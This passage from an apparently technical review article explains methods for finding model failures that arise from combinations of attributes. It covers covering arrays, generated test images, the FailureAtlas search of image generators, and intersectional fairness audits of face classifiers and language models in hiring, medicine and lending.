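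The method then asks a vision-language model whether each object fits a hypothesis and converts the model's preference for "yes" over "no" into a match score between 0 and 1. If the hypothesis is right, errors should become more common as the score rises. For objects with scores above 0.5, the method fits a line to errors against scores within a sliding window and accepts the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. Taking the steepest of many slopes is risky when a window contains few objects, because a single chance error can tilt the line. A stricter version based on rank correlation and significance tests performed about equally well on the paper's benchmark.

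For that benchmark, three researchers studied the mistakes of several detectors and defined 21 kinds of detection failure. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these and to another 21 kinds for a related task. GH-ESD's precision at 10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the tag-based HiBug2 and 0.28 for an adapted version of FACTS. GH-ESD produced 102 hypotheses, of which 74% matched a defined failure, and together they covered 90% of the failures. HiBug2 produced 3,666 tag combinations, of which 36% matched, and together they covered 71%. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses and judged the matches, so it may have favoured their wording.

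The hypotheses based only on the task had a precision of 0.62 on their own, compared with 0.21 for those based on the pictures. Most of the method's success therefore came from failures that a language model could guess without seeing the data. This is useful for listing failures an experienced colleague could anticipate, but less so for discovering combinations nobody had thought of.

One repair suggests that a good description can help. Fine-tuning a detector on all the bicycle pictures in a large dataset raised its bicycle score from 27.2 to 28.6. Giving more weight to pictures that matched "bicycle partially occluded by a person" and using Sagawa's worst-group method raised it to 33.6. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the description from the effect of the change in training method.

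### What planted failures can establish

When researchers plant a failure, they know the right answer, so they can measure whether a method finds it and compare methods fairly on the same data. They can also vary one thing at a time, such as the strength of a correlation. But the results don't carry over easily to other set-ups. Domino has a perfect score on Waterbirds in the FACTS paper, but 0.53 in Konforti and colleagues' test on an ordinary network. One likely reason is that Konforti's group replaced the official validation set, which has balanced backgrounds, with a sample of the training data, where waterbirds on land are rare.

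The rarity of a subgroup matters a great deal when looking for failures caused by combinations. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) applied Domino's clustering to chest X-rays, along with their written reports and metadata, and fixed the planted subgroup at 20% of the test images. Even at that share, in the test with wrong labels, Domino's clustering of the images alone had a precision of 0.667, compared with 0.672 for collecting all the mistakes. Raising the subgroup's share to 30% improved the results considerably. The bicycle classifier's rainy nights are much rarer than either subgroup, at 2% of its test set.

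The choice of failure can also favour a method. Liu and colleagues got their best result, 0.909, by using only the metadata, which recorded the angle of each X-ray, to find a failure on X-rays taken from the side.

Planted failures are least informative about false alarms and unplanted failures. A trained network may have real weaknesses besides the planted one, and a method that finds those instead gets no credit. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore added simulated classifiers whose other errors were random. For the GH-ESD benchmark, the researchers replaced every prediction outside the defined failures with the correct answer, which makes scoring fair but removes the scattered mistakes that could mislead a method in practice. Konforti and colleagues kept the unplanned groups and could judge them only by looking at examples.

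Most of these benchmarks also plant a single attribute per class, such as a land background for waterbirds, so a high score is weak evidence that a method can find combinations. Researchers could easily test this directly by simulating a classifier that makes errors only when two attributes occur together and stays accurate when either occurs alone, then checking whether the method's description names both.

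## Generating inputs to test chosen combinations

The city's 10,000 bicycle photographs include 200 from rainy nights, which is enough to measure accuracy on them. But if 1% of bicycles tow a trailer, only about two of those 200 photographs would show one. PRIME's usual minimum is 30, so the city would need about 150,000 bicycle photographs to test this combination. A model has probably also seen few examples of such a rare combination in training, so it is a likely place for a failure.

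Testers can instead generate inputs with the attributes they want to test. The loan application study did this for text by making paired edits, and Rezaei's group did it for images when checking its failure descriptions. By editing the prompt for an image generator, a tester can change one attribute at a time and keep the rest of the description the same, producing the four versions needed to test for an interaction between two attributes.

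The prompt has to name the attributes, because a generator given a generic prompt also produces mostly common scenes. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) divided pictures of cars into 100 subgroups by colour, background and type of car. When they prompted the image generator Stable Diffusion with "an image of a car" 40,000 times, the rarest subgroup made up less than 0.01% of the pictures. When the prompts named all three attributes, every subgroup made up at least 0.5%, compared with 1% in an even split.

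### Covering many combinations with few tests

A tester can try all 100 of those subgroups, but ten attributes with four values each form more than a million combinations. Software testers have the same problem with programs that have many settings, and one of their solutions is a *covering array*, a list of tests that includes every combination of values for any two attributes at least once. An array of strength 3 includes every combination for any three attributes.

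For three attributes with two values each, four pictures cover every pair:

| Picture | Light | Weather | Rider's clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Bright |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Dark |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Dark |
| 4 | Night | Rain | Bright |

Suppose the classifier misses the bicycle only in picture 4. Night, rain and bright clothing each occur in another picture that the classifier got right, so none of them causes the failure alone. Any pair of them could be responsible, or all three together, and the tester would have to change one attribute of picture 4 at a time to find out. The array also includes no rider in dark clothing on a rainy night, so it would miss a failure that needs all three of those attributes.

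The number of tests avoided grows quickly with the number of attributes. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives 13 tests that cover every triple of values for ten on-off settings, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024. Ten settings form 120 groups of three, and each group has eight possible triples of values, for a total of 960. Each test covers 120 of these, one from each group. Eight tests would be enough if they never repeated a triple, but the 13 tests repeat some.

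For *n* attributes with *v* values each, the number of tests in an array of strength *t* is roughly proportional to

*v*ᵗ × log *n*

Adding attributes therefore requires few extra tests, while adding values or raising the strength requires many. NIST recommends fewer than about ten values per attribute, but has made test sets for more than 2,000 attributes.

### How many conditions a fault needs

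An array of strength 3 is a good test only if few failures need four or more conditions. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, studied this by reading 329 error reports from a NASA data system and comparing them with earlier studies of other software. The 2010 guide gives these cumulative figures, to which it adds network security software:

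| Software | One condition | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% |
| NASA data system | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% |

No failure needed more than six conditions, and NIST's *Combinatorial testing* reports that none that did has been found since. Testing only pairs would have missed between 3% and 38% of these failures. The medical figures come from the 109 recalls, out of 342, whose records had enough detail to count the conditions. If complicated failures are harder to document, their true share is higher.

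It is unclear how far this evidence applies to neural networks. In ordinary code, a few explicit conditions are often enough to trigger a fault. In a sample of 7,685 branching points in aircraft software, 74% depended on a single variable and 98% on three or fewer. An image classifier adds up evidence from many cues at once, as in Alavi's experiments, and has no explicit branch for "orange" or "snow", so some of its failures might need more than six conditions. PRIME's results don't settle this because its datasets had too few pictures to test long combinations. For image classifiers, strength 3 is chosen mostly to fit the budget.

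### Minivans mistaken for snowplows

Metzen's group applied covering arrays to image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They described pictures of minivans by viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, with 4 to 15 values for each, giving 18,720 combinations. Their array of strength 3 contains 1,230 of these combinations. This is close to the minimum, since the array must include all 1,170 combinations of the 13 colours, 15 backgrounds and 6 kinds of weather.

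Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated 16 pictures for each of the 1,230 combinations, and five classifiers labelled them. For each wrong class, such as "snowplow", the method ranks the combinations by the median probability that a classifier assigns to that class. Using the median keeps a few badly drawn pictures from skewing the ranking, but it can also hide a severe failure that affects fewer than half of the pictures.

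One of the highest-ranked combinations was a rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. The classifier ViT-B/16 labelled 300 of 1,000 such pictures as snowplows. When the researchers started from a plain rear view and changed just one of size, colour, weather or background, the classifier consistently recognised a minivan, so a search that changed one attribute at a time would have missed the failure.

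Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowplows are orange and appear in snowy forests more often than minivans, and that a rear view hides the plough. Like Alavi's cues, these attributes could simply add up until they outweigh the evidence for a minivan. The comparison doesn't show whether the failure needs all of them, because it omits combinations of two or three changes, such as an orange minivan in snow on a city street. However, a separate analysis showed that at least three of the five attributes were needed to explain most of the variation in the snowplow probability.

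The array contains less than 7% of the full combinations. It includes every triple of values, but only alongside the values of the other two attributes that the algorithm happened to choose. It could easily omit a combination of four values that causes a failure. It does include any combination of three values that causes one, but a fourth attribute could help the classifier and hide the failure.

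The researchers also tested the ranking on planted failures. They altered a CLIP-based classifier of cars and trucks so that it tended to fail on cars that combined a particular colour, background and type. With 16 or more pictures per subgroup, the method ranked the planted combination at or near the top of the 100 subgroups in most of the 20 trials. However, the researchers tested every subgroup, so the result supports the use of generated pictures and the ranking, but not the covering array.

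The snowplow failure also appears in real photographs. Metzen's group found 16 that matched the description, and the classifiers labelled between 6 and 8 of them as snowplows. One classifier, ConvNeXt-B, made this mistake on only 1% of the generated pictures but on 6 of the 16 photographs. The sample is small, and the researchers used CLIP to find the photographs, so the photographs may not be typical. Even so, the gap is large enough that a low error rate on generated pictures is weak evidence that a classifier will do well on real ones.

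### When the picture does not match the prompt

A tester needs the right answer for every test image, and can take it from the prompt used to generate the image, provided that the image matches the prompt. CLIP classified about 89% of the generated cars as belonging to the requested subgroup, with no subgroup below 85%.

The minivan prompts were more difficult, and the researchers note several mismatches between prompts and images. Many of the "rear" views of the orange minivan were partly side views. "Lightning" usually produced a well-lit scene. The prompt "front view, sunny people" gave the most severe minivan failure for three of the five classifiers, but many of the misclassified pictures contained no people. A developer who responded by photographing minivans in crowds might therefore collect the wrong pictures.

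A more serious problem arises when the generator draws the wrong object. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of real minivans with some combination of attributes, and the generator draws another vehicle in 30% of its attempts. If the classifier correctly rejects those vehicles, its measured error rate will be

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 100% = 33.5%

Almost all of this apparent failure comes from the generator. The researchers reduced the risk by giving the word "minivan" 1.5 times its normal weight in the prompt. Comparing classifiers also helps. ConvNeXt-B correctly classified nearly all the orange minivans that other classifiers misclassified as snowplows, so most of those pictures probably did show minivans.

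An older image generator can produce better tests than a newer one. In the trials with planted failures, Stable Diffusion 1.5 did much better than two later versions, which sometimes spread the car's colour into the background. When testing combinations, putting each attribute on the right object matters more than realism.

Generated pictures can also be too similar to each other. In an experiment with pictures of people, the researchers compared only a classifier's scores for "human" and "ape". For the prompt describing an old African man with long hair, up to 25% of the pictures scored higher for "ape". This is a serious failure, but the researchers note that the pictures looked alike and did not fully represent the group in the prompt, so the failure probably concerns a narrower set of images than the prompt describes. The method also cannot find failures on groups that the generator cannot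 draw.

### Mapping the failures of an image generator

The same approach can test the generator itself, with another model judging whether each picture matches its prompt. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this on a very large scale in *Failure Atlas*. Muxi Chen also led the work on HiBug2.

The prompts combine 758 things to draw, such as a dog or a clock, with 437 attributes. A language model ruled out implausible pairs. The combinations form a tree. The first level has each thing alone, the second has each thing with one attribute, and the third has each thing with two, for a total of about 7.36 million prompts. For each prompt it tests, the method generates 25 pictures. The vision-language model Qwen2-VL-72B then answers multiple-choice questions about the thing and each of its attributes. The prompt counts as a failure if fewer than 80% of the answers match it.

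If a prompt fails, the search skips every longer prompt that contains it. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Prompt | Tested | Failed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thing alone | 758 | 162 | 21.3% |
| One attribute | 134,816 | 113,418 | 84.1% |
| Two attributes | 303,893 | 133,850 | 44.0% |
| All | 439,467 | 247,430 | 56.3% |

The skipping rule cut the third level to 4.2% of its original size, but the search still required about 11 million pictures. With a small network that learned to predict failures from earlier results, finding 10,000 failures at the third level took about 12,500 prompts. Testing in random order would need roughly 22,700.

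The rule also makes every reported failure minimal, meaning that the model passed on all the shorter prompts. For example, SDXL Turbo, the other model in the full search, tended to draw a paper aeroplane when asked for a paper helicopter. It had already passed the test for a helicopter, so the difficulty comes from adding "paper". This minimality is weaker than PRIME's, because a fall from 81% to 79% is enough to count as a failure.

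The search cannot find the most severe failures because it does not add attributes to combinations that already fail. If "red clock" scores 78% and "red clock on a blue background" would score 20%, the search records the first and never generates the second. Slice Finder's stopping rule has the same effect on tabular data. A developer who wants the worst combinations would have to keep adding attributes to the failing ones, which would take much more computation.

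The rule assumes that adding an attribute never makes a prompt easier. Chen and colleagues acknowledge exceptions but call them rare. For example, "a red strawberry" may be easier to draw than "a strawberry". But the search never tests the prompts it skips, so its results cannot show how rare the exceptions are.

### What counts as a failure

Most of the tested one-attribute prompts (84.1%) scored below the threshold and so counted as failures. FailureAtlas uses a fixed threshold instead of a drop from the average, so a prompt can count as a failure even if the generator does about as well on it as usual. A threshold of 50% would have produced fewer one-attribute failures and left many more two-attribute prompts to test.

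The threshold also becomes more lenient as prompts get longer, because the success rate is the share of correct answers, not the share of fully correct pictures. Suppose a generator always draws the right object. A prompt with one attribute fails if that attribute is right less than 60% of the time. If a prompt has two attributes and one is always right, it fails only if the other is right less than 40% of the time. This probably explains part of the drop from 84.1% to 44.0%. The rest may occur because the third level contains only combinations whose parts had already passed.

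For the same reasons, the total number of failures is a poor way to compare models. SDXL Turbo had 439,942 failures, far more than Stable Diffusion 1.5, even though it failed less often at every level. The search tested more long prompts on SDXL Turbo because more of its short ones passed.

The grader also makes mistakes. It agreed with people on 96% of the things and about 85% of the attributes (the paper gives 84% in one place and 86% in another), but it could be much less reliable than that average on some attributes. If it recognised the thing 96% of the time but wrongly rejected an attribute more than 36% of the time, even perfect pictures would fall below the 80% threshold. Generating more pictures would not fix this, because the grader would keep making the same mistake. People would have to check a sample for each kind of attribute.

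Chen's group also looked for a cause in Stable Diffusion 1.5's training data, using a random sample of a million examples. Things and attributes that the model drew badly were less common in the data on average, though some, such as "badminton" and "sensor", were relatively common but still failed. The evidence is stronger for single words than for combinations, because a pair that occurs 2,000 times in the full dataset of about two billion examples would appear about once in the sample. The finding is also only a correlation, and rare things may be harder to draw for other reasons. Training a model with more examples of selected combinations would better test whether rarity causes the failures.

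Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022 and SDXL Turbo from 2023, so their failure counts are weak evidence about current generators. The researchers also examined examples from two models released in 2024. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo often drew a red tomato when asked for a pink one, though it could draw a purple one. Flux.1-dev often failed to draw a grey camera but succeeded with other colours. These examples show that such failures persisted in later models, but they do not establish how common the failures were.

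The results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 also matter for the minivan experiment, which used the same generator. The two studies are compatible, because colours and backgrounds are easy to draw for a car, while FailureAtlas includes many unusual pairings. But a search for failures on rare combinations needs a generator that can draw them, and the generator is most likely to get those prompts wrong.

### Predicting hard combinations from a model's features

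Generating and grading millions of inputs is expensive, so it helps to know beforehand which combinations to try. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to predict this for language models without running the model on the combined input.

A language model represents many concepts as directions in its activations. It has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles. The researchers suggest that two concepts with similar directions interfere with each other when the model has to use both. They measure this with an interference score:

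interference = max over *i* of (1 ÷ *k*) × Σ |cos(*aᵢ*, *aⱼ*)|

Here *k* is the number of directions, *aᵢ* is one of them, and the sum covers all the others. For two directions, the score is 0 when they are at right angles, 0.25 when they are 60 degrees apart, and close to 0.5 when they nearly coincide.

One test asked two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. The researchers kept only questions where the model could answer each step separately, in this case naming George Orwell and giving his birth year. Llama 3.2 3B still failed 78.4% of the combined questions. Ranking the questions by interference gave a PR-AUC of 0.873, compared with 0.784 for a random ranking. PR-AUC is roughly the average share of failures among the top-ranked questions, taken over lists of different lengths. The ranking also did better than chance for OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B.

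The second test used factual questions in ten languages. The researchers took each fact's direction from the English question and measured how close it was to the directions typical of the other language. For Llama 3.2 3B, this score predicted failures better than chance in all ten languages. For two other models, it did so in 19 of 20 cases, although one of these improvements was not statistically significant. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers suggest that this model, which was trained on a lot of Chinese data, may retrieve some facts directly in Chinese instead of going through English.

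The third test used small models trained from scratch on SCAN, an artificial language with commands such as "jump twice". Because the researchers knew all the training data, they could check whether the score merely reflected how often concepts appeared in it. In 11 of 13 settings, interference correlated more strongly with errors than did either the frequency of the concepts or how often they appeared together.

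The predictions are useful for ranking many combinations but unreliable for any single one. The correlation between interference and correct answers was only −0.21 for the two-part questions in Llama 3.2 3B, and between −0.08 and −0.29 for the ten languages. The score also depends on first grouping similar prompts and subtracting each group's average activations. Without this step, the correlation for the two-part questions becomes +0.18, so higher interference appears to go with better answers.

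For OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy did not rise steadily within roughly the first 10% of the ranking, so the questions with the highest interference, which a tester with a small budget would try first, were not always the hardest. Lu and colleagues suggest that very similar concepts may sometimes reinforce each other instead of interfering.

The method requires access to a model's activations, which rules out most commercial models, and the researchers tested it only on language. The score also compares directions two at a time, even when a question involves more, so it could miss a failure that occurs only when three concepts are combined if each pair of their directions is nearly at a right angle.

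## Auditing intersections of demographic groups

An open-ended search can turn up any attribute, such as bamboo or rain. A bias audit instead starts from a short list of attributes chosen for legal or ethical reasons, such as race, gender, age and disability, and checks whether a model treats some groups of people worse than others. An *intersection* combines two or more of these attributes, as in women over 60.

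*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) describes two legal standards for hiring. The EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk and will require their providers to document and manage the risks. Under the *four-fifths rule* in the United States, if a protected group's selection rate is below 80% of the majority group's, the employer has to justify the difference.

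The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw wrote in 1989, in a passage that Rahul and colleagues quote, that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". She was claiming that the two interact. An audit also has the simpler task of finding groups that suffer from two separate biases, because these groups are worse off even if the biases only add up.

### Gender Shades

The best-known audit of this kind is *Gender Shades*, by Buolamwini and Gebru (2018). They tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing test sets contained few dark-skinned women, who made up only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark. The researchers therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden.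 A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into a lighter and a darker half. These are the error rates:

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker skin | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter skin | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
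| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

IBM's system was wrong about one in five women and one in five darker-skinned people, but one in three darker-skinned women. The overall error rate also depends on the mix of people in the test. It was 12.1%, but would have been about 5% with the proportions in IJB-A.

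For Face++, the two attributes clearly interact. Darker skin made no difference for men but raised the error rate for women from 6.0% to 34.5%. (The 6.0% is probably too low, since the other Face++ figures imply about 10%, but the interaction would remain.) The IBM result is less clear because it depends on the scale. Adding the separate effects in percentage points predicts an error rate of 18.8% for darker-skinned women, well below the actual 34.7%, while adding them in log-odds predicts about 78%. The log-odds prediction is fragile because the 0.3% error rate for lighter-skinned men reflects a single misclassified photograph.

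Photographs from different parliaments varied in quality, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the 437 South African portraits. Error rates for darker-skinned women were between 23.8% and 36.0%, and no other group's error rate exceeded 5.7%. Differences in photographs between countries therefore cannot explain the whole gap, although the South African set included only about 27 lighter-skinned women.

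The researchers acknowledged that skin colour might not be the cause, because it could be correlated with facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data. Balakrishnan's group followed up this audit with synthetic faces and found that hair length mattered more than skin colour.

### Fair on each attribute, unfair on both

In Gender Shades, the results for gender and skin type each gave some warning. But a model can satisfy a fairness rule for each attribute separately and still badly violate it for a combination. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. In their example, a classifier accepts only black men and white women. If the four groups are the same size, it accepts half of each gender and half of each race.

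The problem doesn't need such an extreme model. Here is an invented lender's record for 10,000 applicants:

| Approved | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 2,450 of 4,500 (54.4%) | 2,050 of 4,500 (45.6%) | 4,500 of 9,000 (50%) |
| 60 or over | 50 of 500 (10%) | 450 of 500 (90%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| All ages | 2,500 of 5,000 (50%) | 2,500 of 5,000 (50%) | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) |

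The lender approves exactly half of each gender and half of each age group, so it passes any test that compares approval rates by gender or by age. But it approves older men nine times as often as older women.

In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested whether this happens in practice on four datasets. They trained some classifiers to have similar false positive rates for each protected attribute, and others to have similar rates across subgroups. On three of the datasets, the first method left much larger gaps between subgroups than the second. On the fourth, about law students, the first method also kept the gaps between subgroups small.

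### Searching for the worst-treated group

Kearns and colleagues turn the audit into a search for the group *g* with the highest score:

score(*g*) = share(*g*) × |rate(*g*) − rate(everyone)|

The rate can be an approval rate or a false positive rate. For a false positive rate, the share counts only group members whose correct answer is negative. A model passes if no group scores above a chosen limit, γ.

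An auditor can require, exclude or ignore each attribute, so 20 yes-or-no attributes give about 3.5 billion groups. The main obstacle to auditing them is computation. Collecting enough data is less of a problem, because the sample needed grows with the number of attributes, not the number of groups.

Kearns and colleagues prove that finding an unfairly treated group is essentially as hard as learning to predict the model's decisions from protected attributes alone. If a model treats a group unusually, knowing who belongs to it helps to predict the decisions, and a rule that predicts the decisions better than chance identifies such a group. Learning these rules is hard in the worst case, even when they are simple combinations of attributes. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm is guaranteed to find the worst group in every dataset.

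Ordinary learning methods often succeed on such problems anyway, so the researchers use linear regression to predict the decisions from the protected attributes. People whose predicted values fall on one side of a cut-off form the suspected group. To repair a classifier, the researchers retrain it with a penalty for its treatment of that group, search again, and repeat this thousands of times.

In data on crime in 1,994 US communities, this reduced the worst score from 0.026 to below 0.005, while the classifier's error rate rose from 12% to 16%. For a group containing 10% of the communities, that would mean cutting a 26-point gap in false positive rates to less than 5 points. The researchers measured the scores and error rates on the training data, so the improvement might be smaller on new communities.

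Kearns and colleagues point out that the regression might miss a worse group than the one it finds. In the lending table, for example, a regression with gender and age as separate inputs would find nothing, because neither predicts approval by itself. It would find the older women if the auditor added an input for being both a woman and 60 or over. With only a few attributes, checking every combination directly is safer.

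### When the group is small

Multiplying the gap by the group's size allows very bad treatment of small groups. With a limit of 0.02, these are the largest gaps that pass:

| Group's share of applicants | Largest gap allowed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 points |
| 10% | 20 points |
| 5% | 40 points |
| 2% | 100 points |

Older women make up 5% of the invented lender's applicants, and their approval rate is 40 points below average. Multiplying the group's share by its gap gives a score of exactly 0.02, so the lender passes. If a group with half the applicants had a gap of only 5 points, it would score 0.025 and the lender would fail. A group with less than 2% of applicants can never make the lender fail, even if the lender rejects all its members.

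Kearns and colleagues weight each gap by the group's size because rates measured on a few people are unreliable. But a group that is hard to measure may still need protection. An auditor can instead report the group's size and its gap separately, with a margin of error, and collect more cases where the margin is too wide.

### Varying several attributes at once

Auditors of language models can get around the shortage of cases by writing their own. A *full factorial design* includes every combination of the chosen attributes. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* uses one to test Chinese language models on 19 clinical cases. The researchers used two values each for the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance, which gave 32 versions of every case. They ran each version 25 times and collected 45,600 responses in all.

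Each attribute's effect in such a design comes from comparing 16 versions of a case with the other 16. Measuring an interaction between two attributes requires comparing four sets of eight, and the margin of error is twice as large. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a single effect therefore takes four times as many responses.

A *conjoint experiment*, a method that political scientists use with human respondents, shows a random selection of profiles instead and assigns each attribute at random. As *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) explains, there are usually too many combinations to measure separately, so researchers estimate the *average marginal component effect*, or AMCE. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the change in a profile's chance of selection when one attribute changes, averaged over the other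 attributes:

AMCE = average over the other attributes of [P(chosen | new value) − P(chosen | old value)]

This average depends on how often the other attributes occur. In the lending table, being a woman raises the approval rate by 8.9 points for people under 60 and lowers it by 80 points for older people. With nine younger applicants for every older one, the AMCE is 0.9 × 8.9 − 0.1 × 80 ≈ 0. If half the profiles were of older people, it would be about −36 points. That would expose the lender's bias, but it would still average a small advantage for younger women with a large disadvantage for older ones.

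To find such differences, researchers add interaction terms to the analysis, and some methods restrict which terms to consider. *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025) describes a method that allows an interaction only if at least one of its attributes has an effect of its own. With the lender's actual mix of applicants, that method would rule out the interaction between gender and age.

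The choice of scale matters here too. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), a conjoint audit of language models that recommend physicians, accepts one planned interaction only if it appears both in percentage points and in a log-odds model.

Randomising attributes independently can also create implausible people. Rahul and colleagues kept some contradictory personas, such as a man described as a lesbian, but paired each caste only with religions in which it occurs. Even in their sample of 10,000, 47 combinations of caste and class had fewer than 50 personas each, so they based their result for caste and class on four versions of the same person. As a baseline for that interaction, they used two small changes that they did not expect to interact, from adult to senior citizen and from middle to upper middle class.

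### Race and gender in hiring

Language-model audits differ on which groups fare worst. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an audit of more than 360,000 résumés in which leading models gave lower scores to Black men but favoured Black women. Averaging the scores of all Black applicants would partly hide both effects.

Keita and colleagues found higher salary estimates for male résumés in all six racial or ethnic groups they tested, under every model and both recruiter roles. The size of this gender gap may still have varied by race. Differences between racial groups were less consistent across models.

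Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested six small open models, first as recruiters who rated how well a job suited a candidate, from 1 to 10. Some job advertisements used inclusive language, and others used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" that can work as a code for excluding people. These are the average ratings:

| Candidate | Inclusive wording | Coded wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
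| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |

Non-white candidates' ratings fell further than those of white candidates but still ended up slightly higher. The researchers describe this as a penalty for non-white candidates, though the coded wording mostly removed an advantage that the inclusive wording had given them. An audit that used only one kind of advertisement would have reached a different conclusion about how much race matters.

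They also combined race and gender, but only in a test where the models played job seekers and rated their own interest in a job. With coded wording, Black women averaged 6.80 and Black men 6.78. The gender difference was at most 0.16 points in any racial group, and a statistical test found no significant interaction under either kind of wording (p = 0.62 and 0.21). This result does not show how the models would rate Black women as candidates.

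A non-significant result also does not prove that there is no interaction. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a conjoint experiment with people, describes a stronger test. The researchers defined an interaction of less than 5 percentage points as negligible beforehand. They would conclude that an interaction was negligible only if its whole 90% confidence interval lay within that range.

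*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) reports a result that resembles fairness gerrymandering. It measures bias with the *impact ratio*, the lowest group's scoring rate divided by the highest group's. DeepSeek R1 had a ratio of 0.809 across racial groups, just above the four-fifths threshold, and its gender bias was milder. Across combinations of race and gender, its ratio fell to 0.62.

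This drop does not establish an interaction between race and gender. If the race and gender ratios were both about 0.81, multiplying them would give a combined ratio of about 0.65, which is within the reported margin of 0.084. The ratio also tends to fall when an auditor compares more groups, because it uses only the highest and lowest group values.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés that had names with résumés that had none. When the candidate was underqualified, one model gave lower ratings to all six combinations of race and gender than to the résumé with no name, so part of the effect may come from having a name at all. The standardised effects were sometimes very large, partly because the model's ratings barely varied, which makes even a moderate difference look large on that measure.

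### Adding an attribute to existing tests

In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) added attributes to fairness tests that mention one, for instance by changing "female employee" to "older female employee". This produced 479,066 new test items, each paired with its original. For tasks with a correct answer, they counted how often the change created an error and how often it removed one.

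Counting both the right answers that become wrong and the wrong answers that become right matters because the two can cancel out. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 items right. If adding an attribute makes 45 right answers wrong and 45 wrong answers right, accuracy stays at 90%, even though 90 answers have changed. The share of right answers that became wrong would be 5% (45 of 900), and the share of wrong answers that became right would be 45% (45 of 100). In tests of ten language models, the researchers found changes in both directions even where overall scores barely moved.

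The pairs cannot show whether the attributes interact, because they leave out "employee" and "older employee". Some answers may also have changed only because the wording changed, as in the experiments with paraphrased medical questions.

### Medical and lending decisions

*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* reports 136,000 responses from ten language models to 34 versions of patient cases. The models were more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for some groups than for the control group:

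| Patient | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Black and homeless | 1.63 |
| Black transgender woman | 1.50 |
| Low income | 1.49 |
| Unemployed | 1.48 |
| Black transgender man | 1.44 |

The increase appeared for homeless patients of every race, so homelessness probably explains much of the first result. Being transgender could likewise explain most of the odds ratio of 1.50 for Black transgender women.

Some recent models show only small effects for single attributes. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, which covers 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated women's prognosis 0.043 points better than men's on a five-point scale, while GPT-5.4 showed no effect of sex. Claude's confidence was also 0.30 to 0.39 points out of 100 higher for non-white patients than for white patients. Small average effects like these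 do not rule out a larger effect for one combination of attributes, as the lending table shows.

There is less evidence on combinations in lending. The loan tests by Arcuschin's group changed one attribute at a time. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models for racial disparities in mortgage decisions, using 267,936 evaluations based on real applications. The models' reasons for rejecting applicants often differed from those of the actual lenders, and the match was often slightly worse when the application came from a minority neighbourhood. An audit of intersections that compared only approval rates would miss these differences.

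## Telling real failures from chance findings

A search over image tags can make millions of comparisons, far more than an audit of a few planned groups, so some groups will look bad by luck. Suppose a classifier is 86% accurate on a class, and you pick 30 pictures from that class at random. The chance that its accuracy on those 30 is at least 30 points below average is about 1.7 in 100,000. But among a million such groups, all unrelated to the classifier's mistakes, about 17 would show a drop that large.

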